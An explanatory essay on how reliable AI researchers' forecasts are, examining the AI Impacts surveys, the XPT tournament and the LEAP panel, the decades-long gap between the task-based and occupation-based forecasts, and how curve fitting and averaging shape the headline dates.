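# How much weight AI researchers' numerical forecasts deserve

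## How AI researchers' forecasts are collected and judged

AI researchers, the people who build or study artificial intelligence, forecast when machines will gain particular abilities and what will follow, usually giving dates or probabilities. Surveys have collected these forecasts since at least 2009, and the large ones draw a lot of attention. The paper on the 2016 round of a survey run by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to the group's *FAQ*. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), their report on two later rounds, that there is no established method for making such forecasts well. How far to trust a number therefore depends on who gave it, what question they were answering, and how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

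### People and questions

The biggest surveys go to people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. Researchers in the field publish mostly at conferences, so the author lists are a nearly complete record of who is active, and a survey team can write to everyone on them without deciding who counts as an expert. Other projects invite a panel of people with strong reputations in AI, economics or policy. Some add superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Researchers survey members of the public mainly for comparison.

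All of these groups have weaknesses. Superforecasters are practised at estimating probabilities, but their track record comes from questions that resolved within a couple of years, and they may know little about AI. Researchers know the technology, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, warns that surveys may overrepresent those optimistic about its potential.

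Forecasters usually give a year, a probability or a benchmark score. AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two versions and randomly assigns each respondent to one. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents say how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the event has happened. In the fixed-years version, they give the probability that it will have happened by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. (The last date is 40 years ahead for "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts made this slip in an earlier round and has kept it for consistency.) Both versions give three points on a curve of probability over time. Someone with settled beliefs would give points on the same curve in either version, but in practice the wording changes the answers.

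A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. One example is RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from the evaluation organisation METR. For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people predicted the best score that AI would reach on RE-Bench by the end of 2025. METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that the model completes at a given success rate. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April.

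Questions like these are easy to check because anyone can look up the best score as of the closing date. Many of AI Impacts' questions are harder to settle because they concern whether a task is feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get it done within a year if it chose to. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task that hasn't been demonstrated may be feasible too, since perhaps no lab has tried it.

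### The three main sources

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), also called the AI Impacts survey, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the summer of 2022, the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It got 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. In October 2023, it widened the pool to five conferences and a journal, found about 20,000 email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to reduce self-selection by people with strong views on AI's dangers. The team also offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, and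 the team then extended the offer to everyone.

Respondents receive that $50 for taking part, so a careless answer earns as much as a careful one. The median respondent in 2023 took about 16 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire. AI Impacts asks only for "current best guesses" in the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). To keep the survey short, each person gets a random subset of the questions. In 2023 each respondent got questions about four of 39 specific tasks, which left about 250 estimates per task. A low number of answers therefore doesn't mean that people refused to answer a question, since on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

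Grace and colleagues looked up public details of 369 people who had responded to their survey and 589 who had not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, so the sample leans towards academics and the less cited. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence might arrive, which means that most were putting numbers on something they had not studied closely. AI Impacts uses similar figures to argue that people with an agenda can't be driving the results, which seems right. Grace and colleagues say their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and add that they may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress.

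The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) involved far fewer people and took far more of their time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. They forecast catastrophes up to the year 2100 along with dozens of shorter-term questions, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. As the institute explains in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it could not reward participants for accuracy about 2100, so it paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Among other things, the institute wants to find out whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting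 real events. It also plans to compare accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, to see whether the people who do well early also do well later.

The tournament's experts were an unusual group of volunteers. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A gap between the two groups' forecasts could come from expertise or from differences in who signed up and who stayed.

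The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025, and the institute planned to run it monthly for three years. At launch it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the national population.

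LEAP participants explain their forecasts in writing, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations from the first three rounds. For broad scenarios that no statistic can settle, participants predict what share of the panel will later say that a given scenario came closest to what happened. Most other questions have outcomes that anyone can verify, some of them within months. The institute intends to use these questions to find out which individuals and professions forecast best. An anonymous one-off survey can't show which individuals do.

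### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A forecaster's probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability, regardless of what happens later. If an event has a 30% chance of happening by 2030, its chance of happening by 2040 can't be 20%, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2040. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 of 17,793 answers because they gave lower probabilities for later dates.

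Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Checking calibration requires many resolved questions, those whose answers are now known.

Neither coherence nor calibration is enough to make a forecast useful. Suppose that AI systems have beaten none of ten benchmarks in January and three of them by December. Ann had given each benchmark a 90% chance of being beaten and a 10% chance of remaining unbeaten. Her numbers were coherent but badly wrong. Ben had given each a 30% chance of being beaten. He was perfectly calibrated, since three in ten were beaten, but his forecast gave no indication of which three. Cara had given an 80% chance to the three that were beaten and 10% to the other seven. She was too cautious, since every benchmark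 she thought likely to be beaten was beaten and none of the others were, but her forecast was the most useful because it distinguished the two groups.

Accuracy, the closeness of the stated probabilities to what happened, captures that difference. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. (Some writers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure.)

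A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so someone who knows nothing can always get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. A forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by doing the same.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
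| Ann | 90% for all ten | 0.57 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| Ben | 30% for all ten | 0.21 |
| Cara | 80% for the three that fell, 10% for the rest | 0.019 |

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, she expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She minimizes this by reporting exactly what she believes, which makes the first term zero. She can't control the second term, which is largest when the event is a toss-up and almost zero when the event is nearly certain either way. A Brier score of 0.15 on one set of questions can therefore reflect more skill than 0.10 on another. Comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same questions, or against a simple rule applied to those questions.

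When a researcher forecasts a quantity, such as a benchmark score, and gives only a best guess, one can measure how far off it was and in which direction. If she gives ranges that she expects to contain the true value 80% of the time, one can count how often they do. Researchers have compared a number of AI forecasts with results in these ways. Forecasts about 2060 or 2100 can't be scored yet, so any trust in them has to rest on other evidence, such as the same people's record on shorter-term questions.

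### Surprises

A calibrated forecaster should fairly often see events happen that she thought unlikely, so one such surprise doesn't refute her. If she gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Three or more would happen about 7% of the time, which might raise suspicion. Five or more would happen only about once in 600 times, so bad luck would be a poor explanation.

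A single surprise is some evidence against a forecaster. If she gave an event a 10% chance, a rival gave it 50%, and it happened, the odds that the rival had the better view should rise by a factor of five. This holds only if the event was selected fairly. AI forecasters have put thousands of probabilities on record, so a critic who looks for embarrassing misses will find some however good the forecasters are. A fair test uses every question in a set fixed in advance, including those where the unlikely outcome didn't happen.

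The arithmetic above also assumes that the events are unrelated, which is rarely true in AI. One new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science within the same few months. A forecaster who underrated that method will miss on all three, but this is closer to one mistake than to three. Misses spread over several years and with several causes are much better evidence that something is wrong with how the forecaster thinks.

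## Different wordings of the same question give dates decades apart

AI Impacts asks two similar-sounding questions about when machines will outperform people at everything, one about tasks and the other about occupations. In 2023, the resulting dates were 69 years apart.

### Tasks and occupations

Most respondents get the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to outperform human workers at every task. The rest get a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which asks when unaided machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, respondents should ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They should also "think feasibility, not adoption", so whether hospitals would actually replace their surgeons doesn't matter.

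An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, or like one long and complicated task. If that is right, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and HLMI can't arrive before FAOL. FAOL might arrive first, since some tasks belong to no occupation. For any year t, then:

P(HLMI by t) ≤ P(FAOL by t)

The median date is the year in which the probability reaches 50%. When the probability of HLMI reaches 50%, the probability of FAOL must already be at least 50%, so FAOL's median date can't be later. If every respondent considers FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, the same is true of the probabilities averaged across respondents.

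The survey's averages have broken it in each of the three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare. (The team fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves, which affects the dates but can't reverse their order.)

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

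*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the team's paper on the first round, already notes that answers to the FAOL question were much later than answers to the HLMI question, though it calls the two questions "logically similar". The difference was larger than the 44-year gap the paper reports between respondents from Asia, who expected HLMI in 30 years, and those from North America, who expected it in 74.

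The forecasts for individual tasks contain a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. One of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists the forecast for this as 27 years, three years later than the forecast for machines that can do every task. The two forecasts could be consistent, because HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, who might never solve some of these problems.

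AI Impacts ran its 2024 round in December and posted the report in September 2026, under a title that ends "sooner than we thought". *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives that round's median for the same kind of mathematical problem as about 2054. That is no sooner than the 2023 answer, so the report's title can't apply to every question.

### Years first or probabilities first

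The second wording effect comes from the answer format. Half of the respondents are given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and the other half are given fixed probabilities and asked for years. In 2023 the fixed-years group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave it the same chance within 17 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. The fixed-years group also gave later forecasts in the 2016 round and in Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey.

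Anchoring, though an obvious candidate, doesn't easily explain the answers to the fixed-years version of the HLMI question. People estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to drift towards the numbers they are shown, which here are 10, 20 and 40 years. A respondent who gave the middle date a middling probability would put even odds about 20 years away, but the group's actual answer was 34 years.

The answers each format allows may matter more than anchoring. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents have to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely. Someone who doubts that it will ever happen can only express this by giving a very distant year. In the fixed-years version, the same person can write 2%, 5% and 10%. This would make the fixed-years answers later even without anchoring, though AI Impacts has not isolated the cause.

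The format also affects how seriously to take the most distant dates. The fixed-years version asks about dates at most 50 years ahead, but the 2023 FAOL median was 2116, 93 years ahead. Half of the respondents therefore gave no estimate for any date close to the median, and their contribution to it depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the last point they gave.

Grace and colleagues also derived a third estimate without asking for a date. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If a researcher says her field has covered a third of the distance in ten years, the remaining two thirds should take another twenty at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 when people gave dates for HLMI directly and 93 for FAOL.

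That is weak support for the earlier date. The projection assumes constant speed, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Allowing for acceleration would bring the date closer. But 19 years is the figure for the median area, and HLMI depends on the slowest, which would push the date back. Nobody knows which correction is larger.

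### Why occupations come so much later

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They point out that the two questions differ in more than their definitions, so there are several possible explanations to check.

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but this difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Someone who expects a war or a pandemic to set science back by decades could consistently give a later date for FAOL. In 2023, however, the forecast for FAOL reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so for 2047 it must have been around 15% or 20%. The forecast for HLMI in 2047, assuming no disruption, was 50%, and FAOL should be at least as likely on the same assumption. The overall chance of FAOL therefore can't be lower than 50% multiplied by the chance of no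 disruption. For it to be 15% or 20%, the chance of no disruption would have to be at most 40%. Respondents would have to think, unprompted, that a major disruption to science before 2047 is at least 60% likely.

The questions that come before the FAOL question are a more plausible explanation. Respondents first say when four occupations will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last and give a date for that too. The date for all occupations can't be earlier than the date for the slowest one, so someone who has just given 80 years for psychotherapists is unlikely to say that every occupation will be automatable in 25. The HLMI question has no such step, so respondents may estimate when machines will manage some typical tasks and give that date for every task. This would also explain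 how the HLMI date could be earlier than the date for one of the tasks it includes.

It can't fully explain the gap, because the dates already diverge for the named occupations. In 2023 respondents gave later dates for machines matching surgeons and AI researchers than for any of the 39 tasks, and the latest of those tasks was dated later than HLMI. So one group expected machines to do every task by 2047, while another expected them still to be unable to do an AI researcher's job by then.

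Another survey suggests how much forecasts depend on the last few tasks to be automated. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018 about "human tasks", defined as all the tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median forecasts gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of these in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so adding nine percentage points doubled the wait. The 50-year figure points to about 2068, which is close to the HLMI dates from 2016 and 2022 and far from the FAOL dates. So mentioning paid work isn't enough to push forecasts into the next century. But the 99% threshold also leaves out the tasks that a person would have in mind after naming the last occupation to be automated.

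Respondents may also disagree with the premise that occupations are made of tasks. "Task" suggests something short with a clear end, like translating a page or folding a shirt. A head teacher does many such tasks, but she also decides what needs doing and deals with unexpected problems. If machines could do every well-defined task and still couldn't run a school, the inequality above wouldn't apply and the two dates wouldn't contradict each other. AI Impacts meant "task" to cover everything, but the definition doesn't state this explicitly.

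A related idea is that respondents think of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work. Several of the 39 tasks are physical, such as folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house, but a given respondent may not have seen any of these. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers from 2023, so someone could check whether respondents who got a physical task gave later dates for HLMI. Even if they did, this explanation would oddly imply that machines will do all mental work by 2047, including robotics research, and then need another 69 years to handle the physical part.

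Some respondents may have given dates for adoption despite the instruction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes FAOL as the version that "emphasized consequences for employment", and the phrase "full automation of labour" brings to mind a world without jobs. Laws, unions and customers' habits could keep people in work long after machines could replace them. Seven decades would be a long time for employers to pass up machines that were both better and cheaper than workers, but a shorter delay could explain part of the gap.

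The years offered in the question explain very little of the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In the fixed-years version, the last of the three dates is ten years later for FAOL than for HLMI, which might push the FAOL answers later. But the first two dates are the same, and half of the respondents see no dates at all. Replacing the whole format changed the HLMI forecast by 17 years, so moving one date by ten years is unlikely to produce the gap.

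Naming the hardest occupation and reading "task" narrowly seem to fit the results best as explanations. Both could easily be at work, since each leads HLMI respondents to picture something easier than the definition requires. AI Impacts could cheaply test the effect of naming occupations by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the occupation questions before it.

### Different people gave the two answers

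In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and a separate group of 774 answered the one about FAOL. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold the same views apart from chance, and chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large in three consecutive rounds. The same reasoning applies to the two answer formats. It is therefore well established that AI researchers as a group give a much later date when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. The surveys don't show whether any particular researcher would contradict themselves, because each answered only one of the two questions.

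The averages put a rough lower limit on how common the problem is. For 2047, the average probability was 50% for HLMI and around 15% or 20% for FAOL, a difference of at least 30 percentage points in the wrong direction. One person's answers to the two questions can differ by at most 100 points, if they are certain of HLMI and give FAOL no chance. Consistent answers add nothing to the average difference, or reduce it. So if all researchers see occupations as sets of tasks and leave disruption aside, at least 30% of them would give incompatible answers depending on which question they got. The true share is probably much higher, since few people would contradict themselves so completely. But a researcher who saw both questions together, rather than just one, might notice the clash and correct it.

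Very few studies ask the same people both questions. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) comes close. It asked people when HLMI would arrive and which occupations were at risk of automation, to see whether those who were cautious about the first were also cautious about the second. This is a sensible consistency check, but it compares a date with a list of jobs, so it can't show how many years apart the answers to the two questions would be. The survey also measured HLMI against a typical human's performance in various professions, which mixes the two ideas that AI Impacts keeps separate.

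For the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues went back to earlier respondents, apparently the first time anyone had done this for forecasts of AI progress. Forecasts of HLMI had stayed stable, which is some evidence that researchers don't invent a new number every time someone asks. It doesn't show that they would give matching answers to different wordings, because people can answer the same misleading question the same way twice.

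The best comparison within one group of people comes from LEAP, a panel that is surveyed repeatedly, although the subject is much narrower. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long METR's time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of the year, and when it would reach eight hours. Each group's first answer implies a growth rate from April's 1.5 hours, and extending growth at that rate gives a date for eight hours to compare with the group's second answer.

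| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours at that growth rate | Median year given for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

Growth can slow down, so the two answers in each pair don't contradict each other the way the HLMI and FAOL dates do, but the slowdown would have to be abrupt. In the experts' first answer, the time horizon doubles about every seven months until December 2026. In their second, it takes three years or more to grow by a factor of 2.4. In the public's answers, the next doubling and a half takes a decade. The superforecasters' two answers fit together much better, as one might expect from people who practise turning trends into probabilities.

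It is hard to correct for question format with a simple rule, because the direction of the effect varies. In the AI Impacts survey, people who start from a year expect slower progress, but on the LEAP panel, the question that started from a year produced the faster forecast. The year in the LEAP question was only eight months away, and people may follow a visible trend over a few months but stop trusting it over several years.

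### Seeing only one of the dates

Most people who come across these surveys see only the HLMI date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that it gets far more coverage than the FAOL date. VentureBeat's article mentions both in the text, but its headline gives only the chance that AI will beat humans at all tasks. AI Impacts' own *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* summarizes that year's HLMI forecast and notes that the summary "biasedly" leaves out the answers about FAOL.

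The omission matters for almost any practical use of the number, because the same survey, conducted over three weeks in October 2023, produced both 2047 and 2116. A student starting university in 2026 would be under 40 in 2047, with more than half of a career left. By 2116 almost everyone who is now an adult will be dead. A government might start redesigning its pension system if it saw only the 2047 date, but might reasonably leave the matter to its successors if it saw only 2116.

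Adamczewski also pooled the two sets of answers and got a single median of 2073. Pooling uses all the data and prevents anyone from picking the more convenient date. It makes sense if the two questions are imperfect measurements of one underlying belief, but if respondents think of tasks and occupations as different things, 2073 is not their forecast for either.

The HLMI date may deserve more weight than the FAOL date because it has been steadier, moving by one year and then by 13 between rounds, while the FAOL date moved by 28 and then by 48. It also rests on more than twice as many answers and depends less on how a curve continues past the last year in the questionnaire. But a steady forecast can still be wrong, and the people who answered about FAOL had at least spent a few minutes on specific occupations first. The 2116 date is probably best read as a forecast that FAOL won't happen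 within the period the questionnaire covered, and this weaker claim still conflicts with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

The two forecasts differ much less on how soon the event might happen. The 2023 forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of ten years instead of 69. Changes over time are also easier to interpret than single dates, as long as the wording stays the same. Both forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so a reader who followed only one would have been misled about the other.

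## How survey answers become a headline date

AI Impacts calculated the 2023 headline dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average reaches 50%. Each step adds assumptions that the respondents never made. These assumptions have little effect on the 50% date for either question but a large effect on the dates further out.

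### From three answers to a curve

In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. In the fixed-years group, they were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. AI Impacts can't average the two sets directly, because one consists of years and the other of probabilities. Instead, it fits a curve to each person's three answers to get that person's probability for every year.

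Grace and colleagues first clean up the answers. Some people enter a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, so the team subtracts 2023. Others write "never" or "infinity", which the team replaces with 100,000,000 years. They report that the size of this number doesn't affect their results, which is true for their averaging method but not for every method.

The curves are gamma distributions, which statisticians often use for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs smoothly towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. The software picks the curve with the smallest total squared error:

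(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the respondent gave for a date tᵢ years away, and F(tᵢ) is the curve's height at that date.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers in December 2024 and found that most of the curves fit acceptably but more than 15% fit extremely badly. In the worst cases he shows, the curve matches two of the points almost exactly and misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which reduces the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. The cause is the squared error, which counts a gap of five percentage points the same near 99% as near 50%, although the gap is a much bigger change of belief near 99%.

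A more serious assumption is that the event will eventually happen. In the fixed-years group for FAOL, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve fits these numbers well and reaches 50% roughly 150 years after the survey. But someone who gives these answers has accounted for only 10% of the probability. They may expect full automation in the 22nd century, or think it will probably never happen. Either way, the procedure treats them as expecting it eventually, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%. A better-fitting curve wouldn't help, since any probability distribution over dates has to add up to 100%. AI Impacts would have to ask respondents how likely they think it is that the event never happens.

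The curve also assigns zero probability to the event having already happened. This hardly matters for HLMI, but it can matter for individual tasks, because the 2023 survey kept every task from the 2016 questionnaire, including any that AI could arguably do already.

### Averaging the curves

For each future year, AI Impacts takes the mean of all respondents' probabilities, giving the two answer formats equal weight. The obvious alternative is the median.

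Suppose that three researchers answer the 2023 survey as follows.

| | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 6 | 20 | 46 |
| Emil | 8 | 25 | 58 |
| Farah | 63 | 200 | 464 |

These answers all fit a simple kind of gamma curve:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ)

The stretching number θ is 11.9 for Dora, 14.9 for Emil and 119 for Farah. The curves give these probabilities:

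| Years after the survey | Dora | Emil | Farah | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62% | 50% | 2% | 38% | 50% |
| 35 | 79% | 68% | 4% | 50% | 68% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99% | 21% | 73% | 99% |

The headline date is 2058 using the mean and 2048 using the median. The mean gives a later date because Farah is far more sceptical than Emil, while Dora is only slightly more optimistic than he is. If Dora had expected even odds in 5 years instead of 20, with her other answers scaled in proportion, the two extremes would roughly cancel out, and both the mean and the median would give 2048.

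The gap is much wider for higher probabilities. The median reaches 80% in 2068, but the mean doesn't until 2187. By then Dora and Emil are practically certain, so the mean's date depends entirely on Farah's forecast.

Neither method is clearly right. Farah could have answered "never" to everything without changing the median. That is an advantage if she was careless, but a loss if she was the only one of the three who had thought about the question.

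### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski tried several ways of combining the real answers, including averaging the probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does, and averaging the years for each probability. The mean of the years is useless. For an even chance of FAOL, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities group was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Three people answering "never", out of roughly 390 in that group, are enough to produce a mean that large.

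He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasting researchers recommend. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the geometric mean for two people is the square root of the product of their odds. This method gives far more weight to confident answers than the ordinary mean does. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%. But for almost any year, many respondents' curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and even one such curve can push the combined figure to that extreme.

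Capping the extreme answers avoids this, but the result depends heavily on where the cap is. Adamczewski found that raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every probability above 90% to 90% makes the ordinary mean roughly match the geometric version. He thinks this throws away a lot of information, especially since the questionnaire asks for dates at 10% and 90%.

He used the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether he combines probabilities or years. He rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low". He is more confident that flexible curves passing through all three points improve on the gamma curves, but switching to them barely changed the combined results. Using an error measure that penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily made hardly any difference. The gamma curves therefore misrepresent some individuals' answers but don't distort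 the overall forecast much.

| Answers and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His FAOL figure of 2110 differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The far end of these curves means little, as the 80% date for FAOL shows. That date is more than 800 years after the survey, although the fixed-years group gave no answers about dates more than 50 years away. By 2500 most of the fitted curves are close to 100%, but enough of them remain low to keep the mean down. For 2080 and 2100, the mean is around 50%, but almost no respondents are close to it because one large group is near 0% and another is near 100%.

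Switching from the mean to the median leaves the 50% date almost unchanged for each question on its own, much as in the version of the example where Dora and Farah cancel out. The move from 2047 to 2073 must therefore come mostly from pooling HLMI with FAOL. More than twice as many people had answered about HLMI, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers until the two questions counted equally. Weighting by the number of respondents would have given an earlier date. His evidence that HLMI gets most of the coverage comes from 20 articles that cite the survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

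He recommends reporting two points on the curve instead of one date: the median expert thinks automation of all tasks or occupations is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Where there is room, he would add the range of opinion. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

This is a better summary than a single year, but the "median expert" is still a construction, since nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103. Part of the range also comes from the wording, because some people answered questions about tasks and others about occupations, in two different formats. But wording is far from the whole explanation. Among people who answered the same question, about the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median was 30%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

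The shaded band on AI Impacts' charts is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, not this range. It narrows as more people take part, however much they disagree. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample rather than a convergence of views. Adamczewski says a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

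The earlier analysis ran on notebooks that someone had to execute by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski's replacement is open source, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites anyone to use it. A reader who disagrees with one of these choices can therefore change it and see how that affects the date.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A combined forecast can be wide because the experts disagree with each other or because each of them is unsure. If one expert is certain that AI will assist with 10% of work hours in 2030, and another is certain that it will be 30%, the average of their forecasts puts half of the probability on each figure. Two experts who both consider the figures equally likely would produce the same average.

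The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel provides enough information to tell these cases apart. For many questions, panelists give a median and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's numbers, average the curves, and split the variance of the result into two parts:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

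The first part is the experts' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. Across all questions of this type, uncertainty made up 49% of the total and disagreement 51%. The balance varied by question and forecast year. In forecasts of the share of work hours assisted by AI, uncertainty fell from 65% of the total for 2025 to 53% for 2030. In forecasts of the share of new drug sales coming from AI-discovered drugs, it rose from 41% of the total for 2027 to 48% for 2040.

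These percentages are less exact than they look, and the method probably supports nothing more precise than "about half." Half of each panelist's probability lies outside the range they gave, and how far outside depends on the fitted curve. Variance depends heavily on distant outcomes, where Murphy and colleagues warn that their curves may be unreliable.

Even so, the split gives a rough idea of how much one could gain by working out which expert to trust. That expert's own uncertainty would remain. Removing all the disagreement would halve the variance, which would reduce the standard deviation by only about 30%.

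A date may also leave out what the experts disagree about most. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) traced experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects mainly to different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to different views of how soon it would arrive. Two economists could accept the same year for HLMI and still expect very different growth or employment.

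### A predicted share reported as a probability

Even a correctly calculated number can mislead if its description doesn't match the survey question. This happened with LEAP's first report in November 2025. Murphy and colleagues reported that experts on average gave a 23% chance that a rapid-progress scenario would most closely match the world by 2030. In that scenario, AI can compete with and surpass the best human minds.

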